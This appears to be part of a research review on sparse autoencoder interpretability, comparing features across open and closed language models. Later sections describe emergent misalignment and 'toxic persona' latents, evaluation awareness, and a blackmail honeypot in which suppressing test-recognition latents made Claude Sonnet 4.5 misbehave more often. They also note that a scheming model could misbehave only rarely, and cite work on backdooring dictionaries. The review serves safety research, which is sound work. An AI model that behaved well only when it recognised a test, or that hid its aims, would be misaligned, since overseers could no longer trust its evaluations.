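When many groups use the same dictionary, they also share its flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given dictionary has a serious flaw. If ten groups each train their own, one study would be affected on average, and the others could expose the mistake. If all ten download the same file, there is a 10% chance that every study is affected. Their results might then agree and look like strong evidence.

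Three negative results on SAEs are less independent than they look, because the same unsuitable training text may have lowered the SAE scores in each. Smith and colleagues traced part of the SAEs' deficit on harmful intent to the text used to train the first Gemma Scope chat dictionaries. Heindrich and colleagues used chat dictionaries from the same suite in their work on unanswerable questions, and AxBench used them in its tests of the 9B model.

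Shared labels create the same risk, because everyone who searches Neuronpedia for a concept starts from the same descriptions. An attacker can also tamper with a published dictionary so that it changes a model's behaviour, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*.

Sharing also makes flaws easier to find and fix. Delisle and Tan could examine dictionaries used in many studies because the files were public, and Google corrected the training text for every user at once in its second suite. If a private dictionary has the same faults, no one outside the company can discover them.

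### Practices that reduce these risks

Researchers can test a dictionary on their own data before they interpret any latents. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) did this with a Gemma Scope dictionary because the study used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Google had trained the dictionary on the base version. The dictionary passed, with a relative reconstruction error of 0.18. In a small check, it fitted the final formatting token badly, which the paper reports as a limitation.

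The researchers had to change the original test because it divided the error by the variance between texts. The study used pairs of nearly identical texts, so this variance was tiny, and dividing by it made the error look huge. The researchers recorded the new test before looking at any later results, so they could not choose one that favoured the answer they wanted.

A claim about one latent is more convincing if the researcher finds a counterpart in an SAE with a different seed or width and shows that it behaves the same way. If there is no counterpart, the researcher can test whether a group of latents together has the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from several runs into a more stable SAE that explained as much variance as before. This requires several training runs, so it is mainly an option for developers.

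Labels need tests that could prove them wrong. A latent labelled as deception, for example, should be tested on deceptive texts without the usual words, honest texts that contain those words, and both kinds in other languages. Van der Ben and colleagues offer a stability check and a reporting checklist for people who publish label scores. Repeating the scoring on a second random sample of texts is probably the most useful single step, given how much the choice of sample changed the results.

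Delisle and Tan correct for the problem with large activations in existing dictionaries by excluding from the importance ranking any latent whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or above with PC1. This removes at most 4% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur in other runs. They also tested whether five top-ranked latents could switch a model between "is" and "are". The new ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B and left it at about 64% on Gemma 2 2B, where the original ranking already worked.

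Developers can make outside checks much easier by releasing dictionaries trained with several random seeds and stating exactly which activations they filtered out. Training on public text would let others rebuild the dictionary. Developers can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that users can detect whether the file has changed since its release.

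## Measurements of feature similarity across models

Outsiders can compare the features of two open models, but not those of an open model such as Gemma with those of a closed one such as Claude. In the pairs that researchers have studied, the middle layers represent many common concepts in a similar arrangement, and a dictionary trained on a base model usually still works on the chat-trained version. Most of this evidence concerns frequent features in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Even two dictionaries for the same model share only some of their latents, so comparing two models will always leave many latents unmatched.

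### How to match latents from two models

Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't directly measure the angle between a latent's direction in one model and a direction in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired latents that fire on the same tokens, then compared the arrangement of the paired latents in one model with their arrangement in the other.

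Suppose that models A and B both read a text with these four tokens:

| Token | Latent A1 | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| furious | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| annoyed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The activations of latent A1 correlate at −0.52 with those of B1 and 0.97 with those of B2, so the method pairs A1 with B2. Every latent gets a partner this way, even if the other dictionary contains nothing like it. Lan and colleagues therefore discarded pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest activations had no word in common. In their main results, they also removed cases where several latents shared a partner.

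To see how the arrangements are compared, suppose the method has paired three latents, for anger, sadness and Monday. Model A has two-entry activations, and the three directions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Model B has three-entry activations, and the directions are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The directions themselves have different lengths, but the distances between them are comparable:

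| Two latents | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and sadness | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sadness and Monday | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Anger and Monday | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The distances have the same order in both models, so their rank correlation is 1. Comparing distances this way is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). If the method had wrongly swapped the partners of the anger and Monday latents, the rank correlation would have been 0.5.

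Lan and colleagues also used singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It keeps the main directions of variation in each set of latents, finds the combinations of them that correlate best across the pairs, and averages those correlations. SVCCA ignores stretching, which can change the order of the distances, so two sets can have a high SVCCA score and a low RSA score. For both measures, the researchers shuffled the pairs at random many times to estimate the score expected by chance.

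### Related models of different sizes

Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and the first Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 2B, using published dictionaries. Apart from the first layer, nearly every pair of layers scored higher than random pairing would explain. Middle layers were the most similar. RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores.

The researchers also compared groups of latents that activate on words related to one concept, such as "rage" for emotions. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, along with the average score for shuffled pairs.

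| Concept | Pythia | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these scores are clearly above chance except the one for countries in Gemma. That group has only 21 latents, and shuffling would produce a score this high about 7% of the time.

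These concepts are common and easy to recognise from single words. The method was very unlikely to match rare ones, because the Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 4,000 would fire about six times in that sample, too few for a reliable correlation, and one that fires on one token in 100,000 would have an 80% chance of not firing at all. A latent for a kind of deception that seldom appears in the model's input could easily be that rare.

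In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA similarity peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the 2B model (out of 26) and layer 19 of the 9B model (out of 42), near the middle of both. Early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairs at most 0.034. RSA similarity peaked at only 0.22.

Son and colleagues conclude that people can build interpretability tools on the 2B model and then use them unchanged on the 9B model. They didn't test any tools, so their measurements don't support such a strong claim. A latent's number and direction don't identify the same feature in the other model, so anyone who moves a tool between models has to find the matching latents, and some latents won't have a match. Google also trained both models to imitate the predictions of a larger model, which may have made them more alike than two independently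 trained models would be.

The similarity score can depend heavily on what researchers compare. Son and colleagues report a score of 0.63 for a combined group of latents for nature and people, but 0.03 for one for countries and people, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that the models seldom connect countries with people, but they measured the two groups at different pairs of layers, which could also explain the gap.

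### Models from different families

Pairing latents token by token requires both models to split text in the same way. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" after "un" and another after "unhapp", their token boundaries match again only at the end of the word. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, divided text at these shared boundaries and compared four base models' activations at the last token of each piece. The models had about 1 billion parameters each and came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

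They then trained one dictionary for all four models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same thing in every model. Training selects the active latents using all four models together half of the time and one randomly chosen model the other half. The loss also penalizes cases where latents computed from one model reconstruct another model's activations badly.

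The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Latents computed from one model explained about 75% of the variance in another. To check how evenly the models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues counted the tokens n_m on which each model m selects it:

N_eff = (Σ n_m)² / Σ n_m²

N_eff measures how evenly the four models use a latent. It is 4 if each model selects the latent on 100 tokens, and about 1.7 if the counts are 300, 50, 50 and 0. The models used most of the shared latents nearly equally. The activations of these latents also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents that were trained separately and then matched.

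Because the training rewards agreement, these results can't show that the models would have developed the same latents on their own. Joint selection can be misleading. Activations from SPARC, an earlier method, had the highest correlation when latents were selected jointly across the four models, but a lower correlation than SharedSAE's when latents were selected separately for each model. The shared dictionary also explains slightly less than the separate ones, and features that are rare or peculiar to one model are probably among the first it loses.

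*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reached a similar result by translating the activations of four models into a common space and then training one dictionary there. For matching inputs, the 32 most active latents in two models had an overlap of about 0.6 on the measure that Karne used, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was just as high for an OLMo model added after the dictionary was trained. The examples given are again ordinary concepts, numbers and nationalities.

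Li and colleagues used latents to find gaps in training data, then tested whether the gaps found in one model help to train another. They took the latents missing from the data in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, had the same model write examples that activate them, and fine-tuned three models on those examples to detect toxic text. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model ranks toxic texts above clean ones.

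| Fine-tuned model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.4% | 68.2% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a feature space shared between the families. But only text passes from one model to another, and good examples of requests about robbery or cheating could help any model, whether or not it represents those topics as Llama does. In a further test, Qwen2 gained 1.6 to 5.1 points more from gaps found with Llama's latents than from gaps found with its own. If the benefit came from fitting the data to a model's own features, Qwen2's latents should have worked best. Llama's dictionary may have provided a better list of topics.

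The table also doesn't include a comparison with data made without a dictionary. In the study's main experiment, Llama started from the same 39.0% and reached between 44% and 59% with data from seven methods that don't use one. A rise to 49.1% therefore doesn't require latents, though the amounts of data may have differed.

### Chat models and compressed models

Many studies apply a base-model dictionary to a chat model because no other is available. The usual test is how much the dictionary's reconstruction raises the next-token loss. The rows below come from studies that used different texts and layers, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

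| Dictionary trained on | Changed version | Loss increase, original | Loss increase, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 1 2B | Chat, then Python | 0.51 | 4.21 |

The Llama figures come from *Llama Scope*, which warns that the loss may be lower on the chat model only because predicting chat text is less sensitive to errors. The Gemma 2 2B row comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which concludes that the dictionary transfers. It does, but its fit was already rough before the transfer. A loss increase of 0.86 means that the probability of the correct next token falls, on average, to about 42% of its original value.

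Lieberum and colleagues also tested base-model dictionaries on 1,024 replies by the Gemma 2 9B chat model. The loss rose little, and only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat model, although the base dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new chat features that hardly affect next-token prediction. If so, measuring the rise in loss could miss the features that safety researchers want to study.

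*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with copies fine-tuned on chats. The two had similar losses, but the original dictionaries reconstructed the direction responsible for refusal with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the fine-tuned copies. This means that about 26% of the squared length of the original dictionaries' reconstruction points in other directions, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned copies. A group that studies refusal therefore benefits from a chat dictionary even when its average loss is similar to the original's.

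Whether a sparse autoencoder transfers between models can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model worked on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

The two lower rows of the table come from a forum post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* In the Python version of Gemma, the dictionary's reconstruction was far worse than using the average activation for every token, partly because this model had gone through two rounds of training and the chat version of the first Gemma 2B was already unusually far from its base model. Individual latents' activations had an average correlation of only 0.39 between the two versions,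 compared with 0.96 for Mistral, although about a tenth of the Gemma latents exceeded 0.8.

Comparing the activations of the original and fine-tuned models would have predicted this result. Their cosine similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two cases aren't enough to set a threshold, but anyone who plans to use an old dictionary on a new version of a model can run the same comparison in minutes.

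People also compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half of the weights in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B to zero. Their pruning method ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the input it receives, so it would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of 2 before a weight of 0.1 with an input of 50.

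In layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary retrained on the pruned model. The gap was larger for the MLP output, where the original explained 63.1% and the retrained one 75.0%. On tests of editing one fact without disturbing others, the original dictionary did better than the retrained one for the MLP output, while the results for the residual stream were mixed. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Academic groups often need quantization to fit a large model into memory, so it would be useful to know how it affects published dictionaries.

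### Why rare features are harder to compare in larger models

A dictionary of fixed size covers less of a larger model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents stays the same. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly in larger models. A comparison between a small and a large model can therefore miss a feature they share because the large model's dictionary was too small to include it.

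Rare features suffer most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to divide a limited number of latents among the features. If each feature needs only one latent, the best choice is to learn the most frequent features first. They assume that the frequency p of the feature at rank i follows a power law:

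p_i ∝ i^−(1+α)

With α = 0.5, the value used in the simulation, a feature that is 100 times rarer than another is about 22 times further down the frequency ranking. A dictionary just wide enough to cover the more frequent feature would therefore have to be about 22 times as wide to cover the rarer one.

The problem gets worse if some common features have more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle. A dictionary can keep reducing its error by using more latents to cover smaller parts of the circle, at the expense of rare features. Suppose that the error on each such feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary with N latents discovers grows as:

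D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide captures only 316 times as many features. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, 100 million latents captured just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they trained small SAEs on artificial data in which the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped improving the SAEs, which would leave more latents for other features.

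Matching methods also ignore whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan measured this at about a quarter of the variance for middle-layer dictionaries in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. The remaining error seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features and was harder for a new SAE to learn. Some of what is missing may therefore have a structure that wider dictionaries of the same kind won't capture, and two models could differ there without changing their similarity score.

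Scores for whole dictionaries can hide rare features in another way. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) weight each latent by its mean squared activation. A latent that fires at a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens has a weight of 0.25, while one that fires at the same strength on one token in 100,000 has a weight of 0.00025. Losing the rarer latent would barely change the total, even if it were the only one relevant to safety. The method can split the total into contributions from individual latents. In larger dictionaries, low-weight latents together accounted for a substantial part of the mismatch.

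### Evaluation awareness across model sizes

Researchers can track one property across many models instead of matching whole dictionaries. They can do this with a property such as evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes for evaluation awareness on models from the Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss families. The probe signal was stronger in larger models, roughly following a power law, and size seemed to matter more than family. This trend is a better basis for predictions about frontier models than a finding in one small model.

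The trend can't continue unchanged, because a probe's AUC can't exceed 1. Suppose it rises from 0.70 to 0.80 when a model becomes ten times as large. The same power law would give 0.91 after another tenfold increase and 1.04 after the next. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights for separating the examples. Part of the trend could therefore reflect the probe rather than what the model does with the information.

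The signal may also sit at a different relative depth in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested every layer of 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, including Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The probe directions came from 203 pairs of prompts, each pairing a test prompt with a real-use prompt. If the title is right that the depth shifts with scale, researchers can't assume that the best relative depth in a small model will also work in a large one.

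Neither study needed a dictionary, and neither did Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found directions that control refusal in 13 models, according to Lan and colleagues. For questions about one known property, simple directions have so far allowed broader comparisons than SAEs. Dictionaries could help explain what the probes detect. For example, researchers could use Gemma Scope to check whether a probe for evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 responds to signs of a test or only to the wording of exam questions.

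### Similar features and different behaviour

Two latents can also match by one measure and differ by another. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have unrelated directions. To compare what latents do, they remove each latent's contribution and measure how the model's output changes. If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear function, the result would be:

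similarity of effects = similarity of activations × cosine between effects on the output

Two latents whose activations have a similarity of 0.9 but whose effects have a cosine similarity of 0.2 would score only 0.18 when the two values are multiplied. Matching by activation alone would treat them as a good pair.

Suvorikova and colleagues compared only dictionaries for the same model. Researchers could extend the comparison of effects to two models with the same vocabulary, because their next-token predictions can be compared. Lan and colleagues did not test the effects of latents, so their matches show that latents respond to similar text, but not that the models use them in similar ways.

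Even if a feature had the same effect on the next token in two models, the models might behave differently over a whole conversation. Both could represent that they are being tested, for example, but only one might have learned to hide its aims when tested. The difference could lie in how later layers combine this information with other features.

### The distance to frontier systems

The largest model in these matching studies has 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek R1, the largest open model with a published dictionary, is about 75 times as large. The table compares closed frontier systems with three of the largest open models that have dictionaries.

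| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Training | Layers with a public dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Dense | Base and chat | All 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Dense | Chat | 1 of 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | Mixture of experts | Long written reasoning | 1 of 61 |
| Closed frontier systems | Not published | Mostly not published | Reasoning and tool use | None |

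A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture of experts sends each token through a small part of the network. R1, a mixture of experts, uses about half as many parameters per token as Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model. Comparing models by total size alone could therefore be misleading, and outsiders usually can't compare closed systems even by total size.

Reasoning training is the larger gap in the evidence. None of the matching studies included a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and R1's dictionaries cover a single layer, so researchers can't use them to check whether its middle layers are still the most similar to those of other models. The tests on chat models also used ordinary text and conversations. Frontier systems increasingly work for hours with tools, and their activations during that work may differ from any that a dictionary's training text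 produced.

Researchers could partly close this gap with existing releases. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Matching latents between every pair of sizes, on enough text to include rare latents, would show whether similarity falls as the difference in size grows. This would take much less compute than training new dictionaries, but a trend within one family would not show the effects of a different architecture or of reasoning training.

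## Findings reported in both open and closed models

Outsiders can compare what researchers have reported about Gemma and Claude, although they can't match the two models' latents. At least three findings appear in both open and closed models: latents that track whether a model recognises a name, latents for a misaligned persona, and internal representations of being tested. These findings are broadly similar, but editing the latents often has different effects, and attempts to control lying have produced opposite results.

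### What outsiders can see of closed models

In May 2024, Anthropic reported extracting millions of latents from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and put a selection online in a browser that shows the texts on which each one fires. In June, OpenAI published a viewer for part of a 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-4. Neither company released the weights. Visitors can read the examples but can't enter their own text or look up latents that the companies left out.

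Researchers outside Anthropic cannot check many of the claims about Sonnet's latents. For example, Anthropic describes some of them as multilingual, meaning that a latent for a city responds to the city's name in many languages. Karne tested a similar assumption on Gemma 3 and found that many latents failed on Serbian, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that test on Sonnet.

The companies have since published more examples, but apparently no dictionary for a closed model. In March 2025, Anthropic put interactive attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku online for prompts its researchers had chosen. In June 2025, OpenAI described ten latents from a GPT-4o dictionary. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, but no version of Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini.

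A closed model's dictionary would be of limited use by itself. An outsider could measure the angles between its directions, but would need the model's activations to find out when a latent fires. A service that accepts text and returns the active latents, as Neuronpedia does for open models, would help more. The nearest thing so far was the Golden Gate version of Claude, which the public could talk to for about a day in 2024, but Anthropic had chosen the latent and its strength.

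### Recognising a name

The open-model result came first. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

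They then ran Gemma Scope dictionaries on the last token of each name. They scored each latent by the share of unknown names on which it fired minus the share of known ones, a method the Qwen team later used for toxic text. They calculated this score for each of the four kinds of name and ranked latents by their lowest score, so a latent that worked only for obscure films would not rank first. Reversing the subtraction gave them a latent for known names. The best latents of both types were in the middle layers. They also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known-name latent on 6%.

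Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents affect behaviour by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model decline almost every question, and removing that latent's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation vector, so these were large edits. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength.

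Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared about four months later and cited the Gemma study. Its researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace Haiku's computation when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers' graph contained a group of "can't answer" latents that seemed to activate for any question in chat format. Latents for unfamiliar names increased this group's activity, and latents for known names and answers suppressed it. When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" latents were weak or inactive.

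| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen unknown-name latents | Declined almost every question | Declined more often | Did not decline to name Jordan's sport |
| Strengthen known-name latents | Declined slightly less often | Declined as often as before | Invented a sport for Batkin |
| Remove or suppress | Without the unknown-name latent, declined much less often | Without the unknown-name latent, declined less often | Without the known-answer latents, sometimes expressed doubt about Jordan |

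All three models distinguish known from unknown names, but the edit that worked best for making Gemma decline to answer failed in Haiku. One explanation is that the models have different defaults. Haiku seems to decline unless it recognises the name, so strengthening recognition is enough to make it answer. Gemma may answer unless an internal signal marks the name as unknown.

Differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. The Gemma result comes from 100 questions about unknown names, while the failed edit in Haiku was on a question about a very famous name. In one example from the Gemma study, the unknown-name latent made the model decline to answer about a well-known player, but the study gives no rate for such players in Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's researchers report that their edits had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activations, which suggests that the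 graph contains only part of the mechanism.

The Gemma and Haiku studies could not confirm each other's explanations of what happens after a model registers a name as unknown. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name latent made the attention heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name. The decrease was significantly larger than with a random latent in 9 of 10 comparisons. For the top latent in Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly larger in only 1 of 10. Anthropic's graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show whether the same thing happens in Haiku.

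Anthropic studied naturally occurring errors in more depth. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name latents were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Recognising his name had apparently been enough to make Haiku answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of upcoming errors in the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. One latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73, which is better than guessing but would miss many invented answers.

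### A misaligned persona

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws made it broadly malicious, which they called emergent misalignment. The model would, for example, recommend violence in reply to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a private dictionary of 2.1 million latents that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4o's middle layer.

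They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Their search had three steps:

1. Compare each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and see which ones make it malicious.
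3. Adjust the strength for the best candidates so that at most 10% of the answers are incoherent, and check whether suppressing the same latents makes the fine-tuned models behave.

Ten latents remained. The most effective fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others fire on sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad.

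Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were looking for such latents in Llama and Qwen in May 2025, a month before OpenAI published its study. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work, but released their dictionaries and first results. The paired findings are more convincing than most because the open-model work did not begin as an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is a later, fuller open study. It used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen and Google's for two Gemma models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies removes changes that come only from training on that field. The researchers then took the latents whose activation differed most and used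 their labels to choose about 30 per model for steering.

Each model's score is based on eight questions with 30 answers each. Except in the last column, the steering figures below include only strengths at which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best latent | Misaligned answers, worst fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
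| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The best latent in Gemma 3 closely resembles OpenAI's. It fires on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character, and steering with it produced 149 misaligned answers out of 240. In the other models, the strongest latents concern propaganda, manipulation and rigid ideas about gender. Most of the successful latents relate to gaining power or control.

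Part of this resemblance comes from how Vetter and colleagues chose their latents. Following the earlier studies, they prioritized labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and sarcasm, so they were likely to find latents of these kinds. Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment. However, the labels did help predict which latents would cause misaligned answers. In the three smaller models, latents chosen by label caused an average of 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers at their best strength, compared with at most 0.2% for latents picked at random from the same lists.

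Suppression worked less consistently than in GPT-4o. Suppressing one Gemma 2 latent reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields, but suppressing the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. Strengthening a latent that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

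These differences could reflect the models or the searches. OpenAI steered with 1,000 latents, about 30 times as many as Vetter and colleagues tried in each model, and chose them from a dictionary 8 to 16 times as large. A wider search is more likely to include a latent that works everywhere. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a latent changed and how well it steered, so a university group can't safely shorten the search by trying only the latents that changed most.

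In the open study, Vetter and colleagues also traced 23 latents that had caused misalignment to the kind of text that may have produced them. They ranked one million web pages by how strongly each activated these latents. The top pages included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these pages mostly made the models incoherent. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, led to up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. OpenAI had likewise found that human-written training data caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

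Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy. They knew which behaviour to explain, they could measure it with a simple test, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The open study had the same advantages. Agreement between the two therefore supports using dictionaries to explain a known change in a model, but finding a change that nobody has noticed is harder.

### Awareness of being tested

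Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in September 2025, includes experiments on internal representations of evaluation awareness. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", activated more often as post-training progressed. Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress these latents in longer audits and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave.

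One scenario used a series of emails to tempt the model into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppression made the model say much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases made it misbehave more often. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influences some of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

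The "AI safety" latent makes this harder to interpret because suppressing it might make the model less cautious as well as less suspicious, and either change could lead to more misbehaviour. Applying the same edit to prompts that give no hint of a test could help separate the two effects. If misbehaviour increased there too, reduced suspicion couldn't explain the increase.

Readers also disagreed about how much evaluation awareness explains. In the discussion under *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one participant argued that it could not be the main factor, because some of the tests look exactly like situations the model could encounter in real use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would do best to misbehave only rarely, when it was very confident. Outsiders can't settle this by rerunning the tests with other latents.

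Research on evaluation awareness in open models began before the system card. Nguyen and colleagues published linear probes and steering experiments on Llama 3.3 70B in July 2025, and Abdelnabi and Salem published a study of test awareness in open reasoning models in mid-2025. In October 2025, Hua and three co-authors published a study in which they trained an open model to add type hints to its Python code more often when it seemed to be in a test. Adding a steering direction, computed from the model before this training, made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

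In both Anthropic's experiment and Hua's, steering weakened the effect of recognising a test, but the experiments otherwise have little in common. Hua and his co-authors had planted the behaviour, which was harmless, and their steering direction didn't come from an SAE. Anthropic studied awareness that had developed in ordinary training, and measured behaviour such as blackmail. Suppressing the evaluation latents of the Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionaries in tests like Anthropic's would be a closer match, but the open model would have to be capable enough to misbehave in those scenarios.

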